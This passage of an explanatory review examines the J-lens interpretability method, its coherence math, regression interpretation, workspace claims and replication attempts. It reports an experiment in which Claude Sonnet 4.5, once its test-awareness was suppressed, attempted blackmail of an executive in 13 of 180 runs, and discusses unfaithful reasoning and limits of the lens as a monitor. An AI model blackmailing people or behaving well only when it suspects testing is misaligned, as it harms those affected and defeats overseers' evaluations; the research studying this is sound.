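For example, suppose the effects of v at two later positions are 4 and 2 in one context and −3 and 1 in another. Their average size is 2.5. Averaging over positions gives 3 and −1, with an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Averaging these over contexts gives 1, so the context coherence is 1 / 2 = 0.5. Multiplying the average size by the two coherences gives 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

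The J-lens therefore gives the most weight to directions whose effects are large, steady across positions and consistent across contexts. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the readout. Steadiness may explain this result, if the instruction had a lasting effect over many tokens.

None of the three quantities depends on how much the activations vary along v. Suppose two directions have effects of equal size, but the effect of the second changes sign between contexts and cancels out in the average. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 99 along the second, the lens responds only to the first, which accounts for 1% of the variance. Swapping the variances raises this to 99% without changing J.

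In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions could explain, using about 25 vectors at a time. Ostrow and colleagues show that a small share like this is compatible with how the lens selects directions. The size of the share does not measure how important the remaining variance is, and some of that variance may have strong effects that depend on the context.

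The product formula is exact, but it does not identify which features of language have steady and consistent effects. Ostrow and colleagues tested that part of the theory only on artificial tasks, where a two-layer transformer had to track three hidden states. When the states moved at different speeds, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The theory was less accurate for a state whose observed value flipped at random with the context. That state's predicted context coherence was 0, but the value measured in the transformer was much higher.

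### The average Jacobian as a regression

Yan and colleagues interpret the J-lens as an approximate least-squares prediction of the final vectors at the current and later positions. Besides their result for Gaussian inputs, they derive an exact formula for the gap between the average Jacobian and the least-squares matrix when the activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, they find that the resulting error shrinks in layers closer to the output, which may help explain why the readouts are poor in early layers.

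Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Even with Gaussian activations, regression cannot separate the effect of h on the final vector from the effects of other tokens' activations that are correlated with h. Suppose the output equals another token's activation z, where z and h each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Regressing the output on h gives a slope of 0.8, but the Jacobian with respect to h is 0 because changing h has no effect on the output.

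In practice, the two approaches can still give similar directions. To handle words with several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" without derivatives. For each word, they averaged the activations just before it was due to appear, subtracted the average for all words, and multiplied by the activations' inverse covariance matrix. This is essentially a regression. For single-token concepts, it performed about as well as the J-lens at finding and swapping intermediate concepts. This result supports Yan and colleagues' interpretation better than the Gaussian assumption does.

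Yan and colleagues also found that a small proportion of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that affect many others or are affected by them. The researchers then averaged only the largest Jacobians and counted how many combinations of layer and position had the intermediate concept among the top ten tokens. The mean count was 18.7 with all Jacobians, 22.1 with the largest 20% and 16.5 with the largest 1%. Keeping the largest 20% therefore helped on average, though not on two-step questions.

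### The workspace claim and outside tests

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a system proposed in neuroscience that makes a small part of the brain's information available for speech, reasoning and other uses. Their evidence is that J-lens vectors affect the model's reports and that the same vector can help answer many questions.

Some of this similarity may come from the method. The lens selects directions with consistent effects on the words a model produces, so we should expect those directions to be reportable and useful in many contexts. The two-step swaps are stronger evidence, because the definition of the lens does not guarantee that a model will use "spider" to work out the number of legs.

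The estimate of the workspace's capacity also depends on the lens. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that the estimate of 25 active concepts is far higher than the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. They suggest that reading out tokens inflates the number, because several related tokens can describe one idea.

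It is also unclear how far the findings extend to smaller models. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large ones, and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the findings on the much smaller GPT-2.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used J-lens vectors to detect written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. Its classifier averaged 74.9% on five datasets with Qwen3, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. But the classifiers that used activations directly took them from only one token, so some of the improvement over them may come from combining many layers and positions.

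### Interpreting a successful swap or a missing word

A successful swap shows that changing the activation along those directions is enough to change the answer on that prompt. It does not show that the directions contain everything the model represents about the concept, or that the model uses them in other tasks. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap when asked to continue the passage.

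An intervention can also reveal one cause among several. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, since it still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

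A word's absence from the readout is much harder to interpret. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had used the line's length in both cases, but this was visible through the lens only in the second.

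Information can also be missing from the readout because no single token names it. For "photosynthesis", the best the J-lens could show was the fragment "phot". In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts contain little recognisable content, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers hold no reportable content or the lens cannot read it. Effects that change sign with the context can cancel out in the average, as in the example with +1 and −1.

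In an informal post, Viswanath reports adding only the part of a concept vector outside the J-space to a model's activations. The log-probability of the concept's token rose by 21, but the model never named the concept when asked what had been added. A separate tool that describes activations in sentences identified the concept almost every time. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the J-lens sufficient for detecting harmful plans, because a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using the J-space.
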